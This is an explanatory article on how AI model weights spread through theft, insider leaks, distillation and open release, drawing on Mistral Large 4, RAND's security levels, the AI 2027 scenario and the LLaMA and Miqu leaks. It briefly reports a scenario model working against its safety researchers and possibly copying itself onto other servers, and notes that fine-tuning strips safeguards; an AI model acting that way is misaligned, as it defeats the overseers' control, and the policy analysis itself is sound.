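# Stolen, leaked and open AI model weights in scenarios of concentrated capability

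## What a copy of a model's weights gives its holder

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Many scenarios of the world after advanced AI assume that the strongest systems stay with a few companies or governments, which sooner or later reach a settlement. A settlement is a lasting arrangement, by treaty or by dominance, over who may build and run the most capable AI. What happens in these scenarios to copies already outside the control of those few depends largely on what the holders can do with them, which varies a great deal with the holders' hardware.

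### Training, running and copying

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Training uses the same calculation and adds a correction. The computer compares its prediction with the token that actually came next in the training text, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would improve the prediction.

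By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six, only three times as many. Training costs so much because it runs through trillions of tokens on thousands of chips that have to work in step, after heavy spending on data and failed experiments. The resulting weights are stored as a file, which costs no more to copy than any other file of that size.

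A holder can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to change which requests the model refuses. This takes far fewer examples than the original training and a small fraction of the computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a model's built-in safeguards at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. A customer who uses a model through its developer's online service has less control, because the developer can watch the requests, filter the answers and close the account.

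Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, has four main routes. In a theft, an outsider breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights. In an insider leak, someone with legitimate access passes the weights on or posts them. In distillation, one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the model is then called an open-weight model.

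Theft and leaks provide the exact model, with every ability it had when it was copied. This can include a model the developer has not yet released to anyone, which is probably the most valuable kind to steal because it gives the holder a capability that no customer can buy. An insider may only have access to an older or reduced version, however. Distillation produces an imitation by training a new model on the original's outputs. The new model learns the abilities shown in those outputs, may be weaker elsewhere, and still has to be trained on someone's chips. An open release also provides an exact model, but one that its developer was willing to give away, and it is usually less capable than the frontier models, the most capable ones existing at the time.

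The weights file shows the model's architecture, but none of these routes provides the training code and data. Without those, Özcan and colleagues note, users cannot rebuild a model from scratch.

### Mistral Large 4 as an example

The French company Mistral AI, for example, lists its model Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters (each parameter is one weight), of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026). The company opened a preview of the model on 6 October 2026. On 29 October it released the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

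The gap between 1.05 trillion and 52 billion comes from a design known as a mixture of experts. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses only four of them, plus one shared one, at each step. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts must stay in memory in case the next token needs different ones.

A model's file size is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Mistral Large 4 comes to 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 525 gigabytes at 4 bits. The real files are somewhat larger. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives over 1 terabyte for the 8-bit version and about 610 gigabytes for the 4-bit one. The 4-bit file averages roughly 4.6 bits per parameter because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and commonly keep some layers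 at higher precision.

Copying time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 8-bit file holds 8.4 trillion bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit per second copies it in 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours. The table also lists the memory each version needs, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that compresses models to run on smaller machines.

| Version | File size | Copying at 1 gigabit/s | Copying at 10 megabits/s | Memory to run it |
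|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | 1.2 TB |
| 4 bits, by plain arithmetic | 525 GB | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days | |
| 4 bits, as published | 610 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.6 days | 630 GB |
| 1 bit, compressed by Unsloth | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 2.2 days | 256–270 GB |

Many offices and some homes have a gigabit connection. A patient thief might copy the weights at closer to ten megabits a second to avoid detection, and a developer might limit traffic leaving its servers to about that rate.

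A standard server for running the file has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. The 4-bit version fits, though only just if the holder uses the published file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at about $25,000, so eight cost about $200,000, not including the rest of the server.

The fit is tight because the memory also has to hold a cache of intermediate results for every text in progress. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this adds about 20% to the model's own size, which would bring the memory needed for the published 4-bit file to about 730 gigabytes. For an older open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they calculate 123 gigabytes of cache for a text of maximum length. An eight-chip server of this kind would therefore run Mistral Large 4 only on short texts and for a few users at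 once. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral itself asks for four B200 or B300 chips, a newer type with more than twice the memory.

Holders who accept some loss of quality can run the model on much less hardware. By Unsloth's own measurement, its 1-bit version keeps 91% of the original's accuracy in predicting the next token, though a few percent of wrong tokens may do more damage in a long task than in a short answer. According to Spider's Web, Hugging Face's team also ran the model on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The team must have used one of the more compressed versions, because the official 4-bit file is too large for that machine.

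A small actor (a person, group, firm or minor state that could not train a frontier model itself) can run a trillion-parameter model on hardware that fits on a desk. Training a model of that size takes far more hardware. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres.

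### One copy and a fleet

The Apple desktop produces about 1.3 million tokens a day when it runs continuously. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens on its own service, so a day's output from that copy is worth less than $3.

If Mistral used its 3,800 training chips to run the model, they would hold 950 copies at four chips per copy. Each copy could serve many users at the same time, because a chip can read the weights from memory once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. The desktop copy comes from the same training as these 950 and, apart from losses due to compression, is as good as any of them at a single task, but the 950 would get far more work done.

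How much hardware a holder needs depends on the task. Writing one program or answering one hard question takes a single running copy and some time. Monitoring a whole population's messages, attacking ten thousand targets in a week, or doing the work of a large research institute takes many copies running at once, which requires chips, electricity and buildings. A holder can rent chips, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as often the more accessible option, but the chips' owner may notice the model and can shut it down. Selling access to a stolen model is also an unpromising business, because the developer can generally run the same model more cheaply.

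Even a holder with ample hardware may lack the skill and materials to act on what the model produces. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, supplies and practical experience. These requirements are a real obstacle to making biological and chemical weapons, although a good enough model reduces the knowledge a holder must already have.

The brake is much weaker for cyberattacks, because the output is itself software. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, an end-to-end cybersecurity test, the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 82%. Two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0% and 1%, with a note that each declined some tasks. On another test in the same index, they scored 37% and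 27%, while Mistral's model scored 16%. The near-zero scores therefore probably reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. For some work, the holder of a weaker open model may get more out of it than a customer gets from a stronger closed one.

Mistral's model refused 96.6% of malicious requests in the company's own tests, but fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into the weights. Mistral also warns that the protections on its online service do not carry over to copies that others host, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The licence forbids selling the model as a service without a separate agreement, but this will restrain few holders other than companies with a reputation and assets to lose.

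The means to improve the model are harder to get. Light fine-tuning takes little compute, but more ambitious changes quickly require much more. Going by Solaiman and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B, running the model in its original precision takes 11 H100 chips, while fine-tuning all of its weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, equivalent to about 41 H100s. Training a successor takes a cluster like Mistral's, as well as people and methods that don't come with the weights.

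Meanwhile, the original developer keeps improving its model. Between the preview and the release, Mistral gave its model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. According to Lautier, this raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks through typed computer commands, from 28% to 41%. A thief who had copied the weights on the day of the preview would have only the 28% version. A copy therefore falls behind newer models fairly quickly, but it keeps all its abilities. A model that could help with something dangerous in October can still do so years later, on cheaper chips.

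A stolen copy might help its holder catch up with the developer instead of falling behind, but only if the model is good enough at AI research to speed up work on its successor and the holder has enough computing power. A state with large data centres could run thousands of copies to do this research, while a group with one server could do very little of it.

### What a settlement has to assume

A settlement that keeps capability concentrated by keeping the files in few hands rests on a separate bet for each route.

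Preventing theft requires every site that holds the weights to withstand every capable attacker for as long as the model matters. If the attackers include the strongest states, this means reaching SL5, the highest level on the scale that RAND, an American research institute, uses to rank developers' security. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and the developer may not notice the theft because the original file stays where it was.

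Preventing insider leaks depends on everyone with access to the weights staying loyal, or on no single person being able to move a terabyte out of the building. The file's size helps somewhat because it slows the transfer. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, it has almost ten days to notice the 8-bit version leaving, or about two days if the leaker first compresses it to 1 bit. A leak can also spread a model further than a theft, since a government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, while a leaker who posts the file makes it available to everyone.

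Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the imitator trains on the model's answers and never needs the weights. A scenario in which capability stays concentrated therefore needs a different assumption here: that the answers developers sell are too few to train a nearly as capable model, that developers sell to fewer people, or that would-be imitators lack the chips for the training.

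Open release is the hardest to prevent, because every developer that can get near the frontier, in every country, has to keep its weights private, including those that may not have joined the settlement. Restraint by American companies alone would not be enough. Mistral trained its model in Europe, and Tom's Hardware counts at least five Chinese open models that scored higher than the preview on Artificial Analysis's general index.

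The bet is that copies already outside the developer's control will stay too weak to matter, even after their holders have fine-tuned them for years and hardware prices have fallen. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come "with no undo button", and a developer cannot by itself take a capability away from those who already hold it.

A settlement could instead leave the weights uncontrolled and restrict hardware, so that anyone may hold a copy but only a few can run many copies at once. That might well be enough to limit population-wide surveillance or large automated research programmes. It offers much less protection against what someone can do with a single copy on a desktop computer, which increases with each stronger model that gets out.

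## The theft of the leading model in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop through 2027. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues set it in 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, although their median dates were somewhat later. At one of the story's turning points, a rival state steals a model's weights.

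The story follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain is American and three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese company. By early 2026 OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up its own research. This gives a rival a new reason to steal the weights, since a copy of Agent-1, OpenBrain's model at the time, would let China do its AI research nearly 50% faster. Chinese intelligence agencies start planning a theft in mid-2026. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they decide to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 now, even though the later model may be better defended.

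The leading model is Agent-2, which by January 2027 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain does not release it. According to a note in *AI 2027*, only 200 of the company's researchers and 50 government officials know its full abilities, but the project has several spies, many of whom China has coerced, for example through their families.

In February 2027, soon after OpenBrain briefs the US government on Agent-2, China steals the model's weights. A monitoring system notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The President adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single hardened site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, having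 started too late and infiltrated the wrong places.

OpenBrain and DeepCent now both have Agent-2, and each is backed by a government. DeepCent needs about a month to run the model efficiently on its mixture of older and domestic chips. By August it has trained the model further, but it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's AI computing power while OpenBrain has 20%. By then OpenBrain has built Agent-3, and the Chinese leadership concludes that China will have to train its own models from now on.

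The theft probably matters most because it makes pausing harder for OpenBrain. DeepCent was about six months behind before the theft and is two months behind in the autumn. When OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, they ask the company to stop using it. Their opponents answer that a pause could give China the lead. This argument would have been much weaker if OpenBrain were still six months ahead.

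*AI 2027* also considers what terrorists could do with a stolen model. In July OpenBrain starts selling access to Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. An outside evaluator fine-tunes it on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making them. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation, but in the scenario nobody steals them. A model might also escape without being stolen. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers and install copies of itself there, though the tests don't show whether it would.

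### Five classes of attacker

The security levels in the story come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They collected 38 attack methods that could help someone steal a model's weights and asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. Each class has all the means of the classes below it. A developer is at SL3, for example, if it can withstand the third class.

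Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, wrote a supplement on security. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, lists the five classes with these resources:

| Level | Attackers it has to withstand | Budget, up to | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Several days | |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on low-priority attacks | $10,000 | Several weeks | |
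| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | $10 million | A year | About 100 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

The budgets can mislead because, as RAND points out, a state that has already built tools for other operations spends far less on the next one than it would if it started from nothing. The experts also agreed much more about the first three classes than about the top two. Estimates of what SL4 and SL5 require are therefore the least certain part of the scale, and a settlement among great powers depends on them.

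### What the supplement forecasts

Dean brings the scale closer to a measurement. In his version, a developer has reached a level if it can, with 95% probability, stop an attacker of that class from stealing a frontier model's weights in under two months. The time limit determines how fast the attacker has to get the file out.

Even with a 95% chance of stopping each theft attempt, the risk adds up over repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker of the matching class tries every two months, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that the developer keeps its weights secure is then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, over one year and 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, over five years. Real attempts would not be independent, because a defender learns from a failed one, and 5% is the highest risk that the definition allows. Even so, a developer that barely meets the definition would offer poor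 protection for a settlement meant to last decades, unless old models soon stop being dangerous.

Dean estimated that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024, with about 1,000 employees who could interact with the weights in their daily work. Google may have been at SL3. He expected little change in 2025, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek was publishing models not far behind the American ones, which made secrecy less valuable. He expected the move to SL3 in 2026, when models would begin to speed up AI research noticeably and a lead would be more valuable. The main task at that stage is to restrict high-bandwidth connections out of the data centres.

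On this timetable, OpenBrain is at SL3 when it faces an operation of the fifth class in early 2027, so the theft's success is unsurprising. The company then moves to SL4. Getting from SL3 to SL5 takes about twelve months in both the United States and China, even with a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are better than people at cybersecurity. China reaches SL5 a few months before the United States, in late 2027, because it has concentrated its work in one place.

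The delay comes partly from how companies train large models. *AI 2027* explains in a note that the simplest reliable defence would be to close every high-bandwidth connection, but data centres that train a model together have to exchange its weights quickly. OpenBrain keeps those links open, monitors them more closely and adds a layer of encryption.

Employees are the other weak point. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company have authorised access to more than a tenth of its most valuable recent findings in 2024, and about 2,000 in 2026. The number falls to 200 and then 100 in 2027 as AI takes over the research and the company locks out most of its staff. He assumes that 0.5% of these people leak to the other side in 2024 (five people) and 1% at the peak in 2026 (twenty people).

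Dean thinks that even a group of 200 would probably include at least one spy or coerced person. His rates imply this. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised is 63%, and at 1% it is 87%. However, the starting rate only roughly matches the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the 1940s, and one wartime project is weak evidence about a modern company.

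Some of the forecasts also draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and mostly thought that companies would need government help to reach SL5. They agreed less firmly that reaching it would take top-priority help and more than six months. People who attend such workshops are more likely than most to take the threat seriously, so the polls are better evidence of how hard the defence is than of how likely a theft is.

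### Why secrets are harder to protect than weights

A rival that cannot get the weights may still learn how to make them. Dean sets a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, the methods that improve a model or make it cheaper to train. A developer passes if an attacker gets no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most important kilobytes of findings from the past month. He says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. His figures, 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes a month, give a ratio of two billion, which strengthens his point. A kilobyte is about half a page of text, which a researcher can memorize.

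*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to algorithmic secrets and identifies 44 methods of attack. Secrets sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give one away. Limiting outgoing traffic can't prevent such leaks. The experts consulted for the paper considered recruiting or exploiting people highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

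The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest security levels, this means isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These rules hinder ordinary research more than a locked server does, and companies may need government help to introduce some of them.

Secrets are valuable to anyone who trains models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer a year behind on methods would need almost three times as much computing power for the same result. But secrets, unlike weights, help only developers with large clusters of chips. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies, but their government gains little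 from them because it has no notable project of its own.

### Whether the thief keeps the copy

In *AI 2027*, only states try to steal the leading model, and China, which succeeds, gives it only to its own leading company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures scenario, also has China steal Agent-2. But non-state actors could steal a model too, and a thief may not keep its copy secret.

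Dean estimates that several American companies were at SL2 throughout 2025. By definition, they could not reliably stop attackers of the third class, which includes criminal groups with a million dollars and employees with a grudge. If no such attacker stole a frontier model that year, a lack of motive may explain it better than good security, since anyone who wanted a strong model could download an open one. Open models become a less attractive alternative as the best closed models become able to do things that no open model can.

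Reaching SL3 in 2026 should keep out most criminals, though perhaps not for long. The scale classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people they employ, with ten in the third class and a hundred in the fourth. Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and its owner can run thousands of copies. A criminal group with such a model might do the work of a much larger team on the same budget. It would still lack a state's spies and the infrastructure states build over decades, and defenders would have AI too, so a comparison based only on headcount probably overstates how much the group would gain.

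Some developers also have to worry about theft by their own government. RAND's analysis assumes a foreign thief, and RAND notes that protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

China has good reasons to keep Agent-2 to itself. The model speeds up research for whoever holds it, so sharing it would help competitors, and others could use a published copy against China. These reasons weaken if China expects to lose. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, DeepCent is falling further behind, its stolen model is out of date, and American diplomats have dismissed Chinese interest in an arms control treaty. China might then give Russia the weights in exchange for something it needs, or even publish them to deprive OpenBrain of customers and the United States of an exclusive advantage. The scenario does not explore either possibility,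 and open-weight models play almost no part in it.

China could also lose its copy unintentionally. In Dean's forecast, DeepCent reaches SL5 only in late 2027, so for most of the year a top-priority operation by another state could probably overcome the defences around Agent-2. An American spy remains inside DeepCent until May. OpenBrain can improve its own security, but it has no control over how DeepCent protects the same file. Even organisations that specialise in secrecy suffer severe breaches. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the victims, citing press reports on secrets stolen from the National Security Agency and on a collection of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks obtained.

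Some other thieves would have stronger reasons to publish the weights. A criminal group could threaten to publish them unless the developer pays, and might sometimes have to carry out the threat to be believed. An employee who thinks that the company is dangerous, or that everyone should have the technology, might post the weights and ask for nothing in return. A terrorist group would more likely keep its copy secret and use it.

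An attacker with a million dollars could afford the hardware to load the stolen model. A file of 2 terabytes fills the memory of 25 H100 chips, which cost about $625,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues give.

Two governments holding the same model is one of the more manageable results of a theft, because they can negotiate a settlement and each can find the other's large data centres. If a criminal group has the file, or anyone can download it, a treaty between Washington and Beijing cannot bind every holder.

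### The record of known thefts

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. The most recent attempt to collect more comes from Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. At the end of September 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights illegally, and asked what security measures they had in place.

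Alper reported on the letters for Reuters on 1 October. In the agency's French version of the story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper writes that few cases of weight theft are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead, while a theft by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. *AI 2027* covers only the first danger. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

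Two years earlier, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, both through people who had permission to use them, and neither leak resembles the operation against OpenBrain.

The short list of known cases is better evidence about public leaks than about thefts by states. When someone posts weights on the internet, people download them and the developer usually finds out, so public leaks of frontier models are probably about as rare as they appear. States keep their thefts quiet. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a known theft by China is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Thefts by criminals who sell the file privately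 would be harder to detect than public leaks but easier than state thefts.

Senators have also asked AI companies for the figures that Dean had to estimate. In a letter that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published in April, they asked how many people have privileged access to the companies' weights, how that number has changed, and whether the companies believe they can robustly protect the weights from China. In the letter to Amazon, they asked how the company vets employees with this access and watches for insider threats, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Full answers would let outsiders, who otherwise have little evidence, check whether companies have reached SL3 in 2026, as Dean forecast.

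### Whether companies are on track

Several developers have made security promises in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. These documents tie a model's safeguards, including its security, to how capable and dangerous it is. RAND calls these frameworks voluntary and argues that companies and policymakers need a common way to judge how much protection the promised measures provide.

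Someone also has to check that a promise is kept. A separate RAND report looked at how governments enforce security standards in high-risk sectors such as the nuclear and chemical industries. Successful systems had capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. A company that writes its own policy supplies the requirements, but it can usually change them when they become inconvenient.

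Good security slows research, so companies are under strong pressure to put it off. In *AI 2027*, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security. They are very capable, but the company mostly blocks them from introducing rules that would slow its researchers. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make, and it recommended starting immediately. In the scenario, the government makes security a priority only after the theft. By the time OpenBrain could withstand a similar theft, DeepCent has had Agent-2 for most of a year.

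## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Neither of the two leaks that RAND counted involved a break-in, so it made little difference what class of attacker the developers' systems could withstand.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. OpenAI and Google let customers use their newest models only through online services, but Meta sent the weights to researchers who applied. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would decide case by case on applications from academics, industry laboratories, and people in government or civil society. The licence prohibited commercial use.

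On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Willison (2023) recounts in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

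Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also defended its way of sharing LLaMA, the same method it had used for earlier language models.

Meta then tried to have copies removed. One target was llama-dl, a GitHub project whose script downloaded the weights. Within hours, Meta shut off the link the script used, but the project's owner had the files on another server and pointed the script there. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub applied to all 403 repositories consisting of the project and its forks. Meta made a similar request to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero asked Meta and the uploader to discuss the matter in public.

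The requests removed some convenient ways to get LLaMA but did not affect the torrent or the copies on people's computers. Eleven weeks after the GitHub notice, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability".

A takedown request can remove many copies from one site, but not copies hosted elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the leaked source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, then narrowed its request to 96 because the first had reached more accounts than intended. Copyright is also an uncertain basis for removing weights, because a court might decide that numbers produced by an automatic training process have no human author.

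Meta had limited reason to fight the leak harder. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Fortune (2024) reported that the first LLaMA had become popular with developers after the leak because it was free and state-of-the-art. The senators suspected that Meta had never much minded the leak. They wrote that it should have known the model would spread, and noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to Meta's commercial success. A developer that wanted to keep a model secret would probably have responded faster, but the weights would still have been shared by torrent.

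### What outsiders built on LLaMA

Willison gives dates for the first steps after the leak. Later steps appear in a leaked memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA |
| 3 March | The torrent appears on 4chan |
| 10 March | Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, releases llama.cpp, a program for running compressed versions on a MacBook |
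| 12 March | The smallest model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, at about 10 seconds per token |
| 13 March | The model runs on a phone, and Stanford releases Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions |
| 20 March | Meta sends its notice to GitHub |
| 3 April | Berkeley launches Koala, a chatbot that users prefer to ChatGPT, or like equally well, more than half the time |

By the time Meta wrote to GitHub, people were already running LLaMA on laptops. Gerganov's program stored each parameter in 4 bits, which shrank the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 gigabytes. According to Meta, this model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, on most tests. Willison had it running on his laptop eight days after the leak. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could do that.

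Much of the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A *B* of 4,096 by 8 and an *A* of 8 by 4,096 together contain 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

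The memo puts the cost of such an update at about $100. People can share the update without the original weights, and the memo's author considered it independent of Meta's licence. A takedown of the original weights therefore doesn't remove the updates, which still work for anyone who has a copy of those weights.

The author also predicted that open models would eventually overtake Google's and OpenAI's. Patel and Ahmad disagreed when they published the memo, and in October 2026 the strongest models are still closed. The memo is more useful as a record of how quickly hobbyists and university groups began work. It also suggests that they would have reached the same results without the leak, only later. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, and the author thought this ended the community's dependence on LLaMA.

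The senators could point to only modest harm. LLaMA would write a scam note posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and people had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. LLaMA was about as capable as GPT-3, so these examples provide little evidence of what a leak of a much stronger model would do.

### Miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that people soon suspected it came from Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

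Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It was still better than most models the public could download. In early tests by users, it mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder. Once a developer has a better model, it may guard the old one less carefully, even if outsiders have nothing as good as the old one.

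The leaker had a compressed version rather than the original. The *miqu-1-70b* page by miqudev lists three files. The largest is 48.8 gigabytes, which takes six and a half minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second. Limits on Mistral's own outgoing traffic would not have prevented the leak, because the customer already had the file.

Mistral apparently did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might credit Mistral, and the files were still there about a year later. In the Hugging Face discussion below his comment, titled *Might consider attribution*, one user reported running Miqu on a rented server for $30 a month. Others had converted the files back to 16 bits per parameter. This cannot restore the precision lost in compression, but it makes further training easier.

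Miqu therefore doesn't show whether a quick takedown would have worked, but by the time Mistral confirmed the leak, users had already made copies that removing the original page would not have deleted. Some users built new models from these copies. One such model, *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, stacks three overlapping sections of the leaked model to make a larger one, and was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

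Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark. If a developer marks each customer's copy differently, it can trace a leaked file to the customer who received it. Mistral may have identified the source this way, although Mensch did not say so. A watermark might deter a leaker who expects punishment, but it cannot stop a leaked file from circulating.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

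One person with access can make a model's weights available to everyone at once by posting the file, so the developer's risk depends heavily on how many people can copy the weights.

Suppose *n* people hold a copy and each independently leaks it with probability *p* at some point while the model matters. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for *p* = 0.1%. Its last column shows the chance that at least two holders are willing to leak, which matters if the developer requires two people to approve any copying of the weights.

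| Holders | At least one willing to leak | At least two willing to leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |

A two-person rule helps more than the last column suggests, because anyone who wants to get around it must also find a partner without alerting anyone else. It helps most in a small group.

The value of *p* is unknown, and LLaMA gives only a rough idea of it. Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access, though many of these probably came after the leak, and the senators had to ask how many it had approved. If there were 1,000 holders in the first week, a 0.07% chance of each one leaking the weights that week would have made a leak as likely as not. However, researchers who had filled in a form had little to lose, and vetted employees should be far less likely to leak. LLaMA and Miqu are also known because they leaked. Meta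 said it had shared earlier models in the same way, and those apparently did not leak.

Holders' chances of leaking are also linked, since a scandal at the company, or a widespread belief that its work is dangerous, could make many of them willing to leak at the same time. In an extreme case, each holder has a 10% chance of leaking if a crisis occurs and no chance otherwise, and the crisis has a 1% chance of occurring. Each person's overall risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 holders is about 1%, compared with 63% if they acted independently, because leaks happen only in a crisis. If the crisis occurs, a leak is almost certain and a two-person rule offers hardly any protection.

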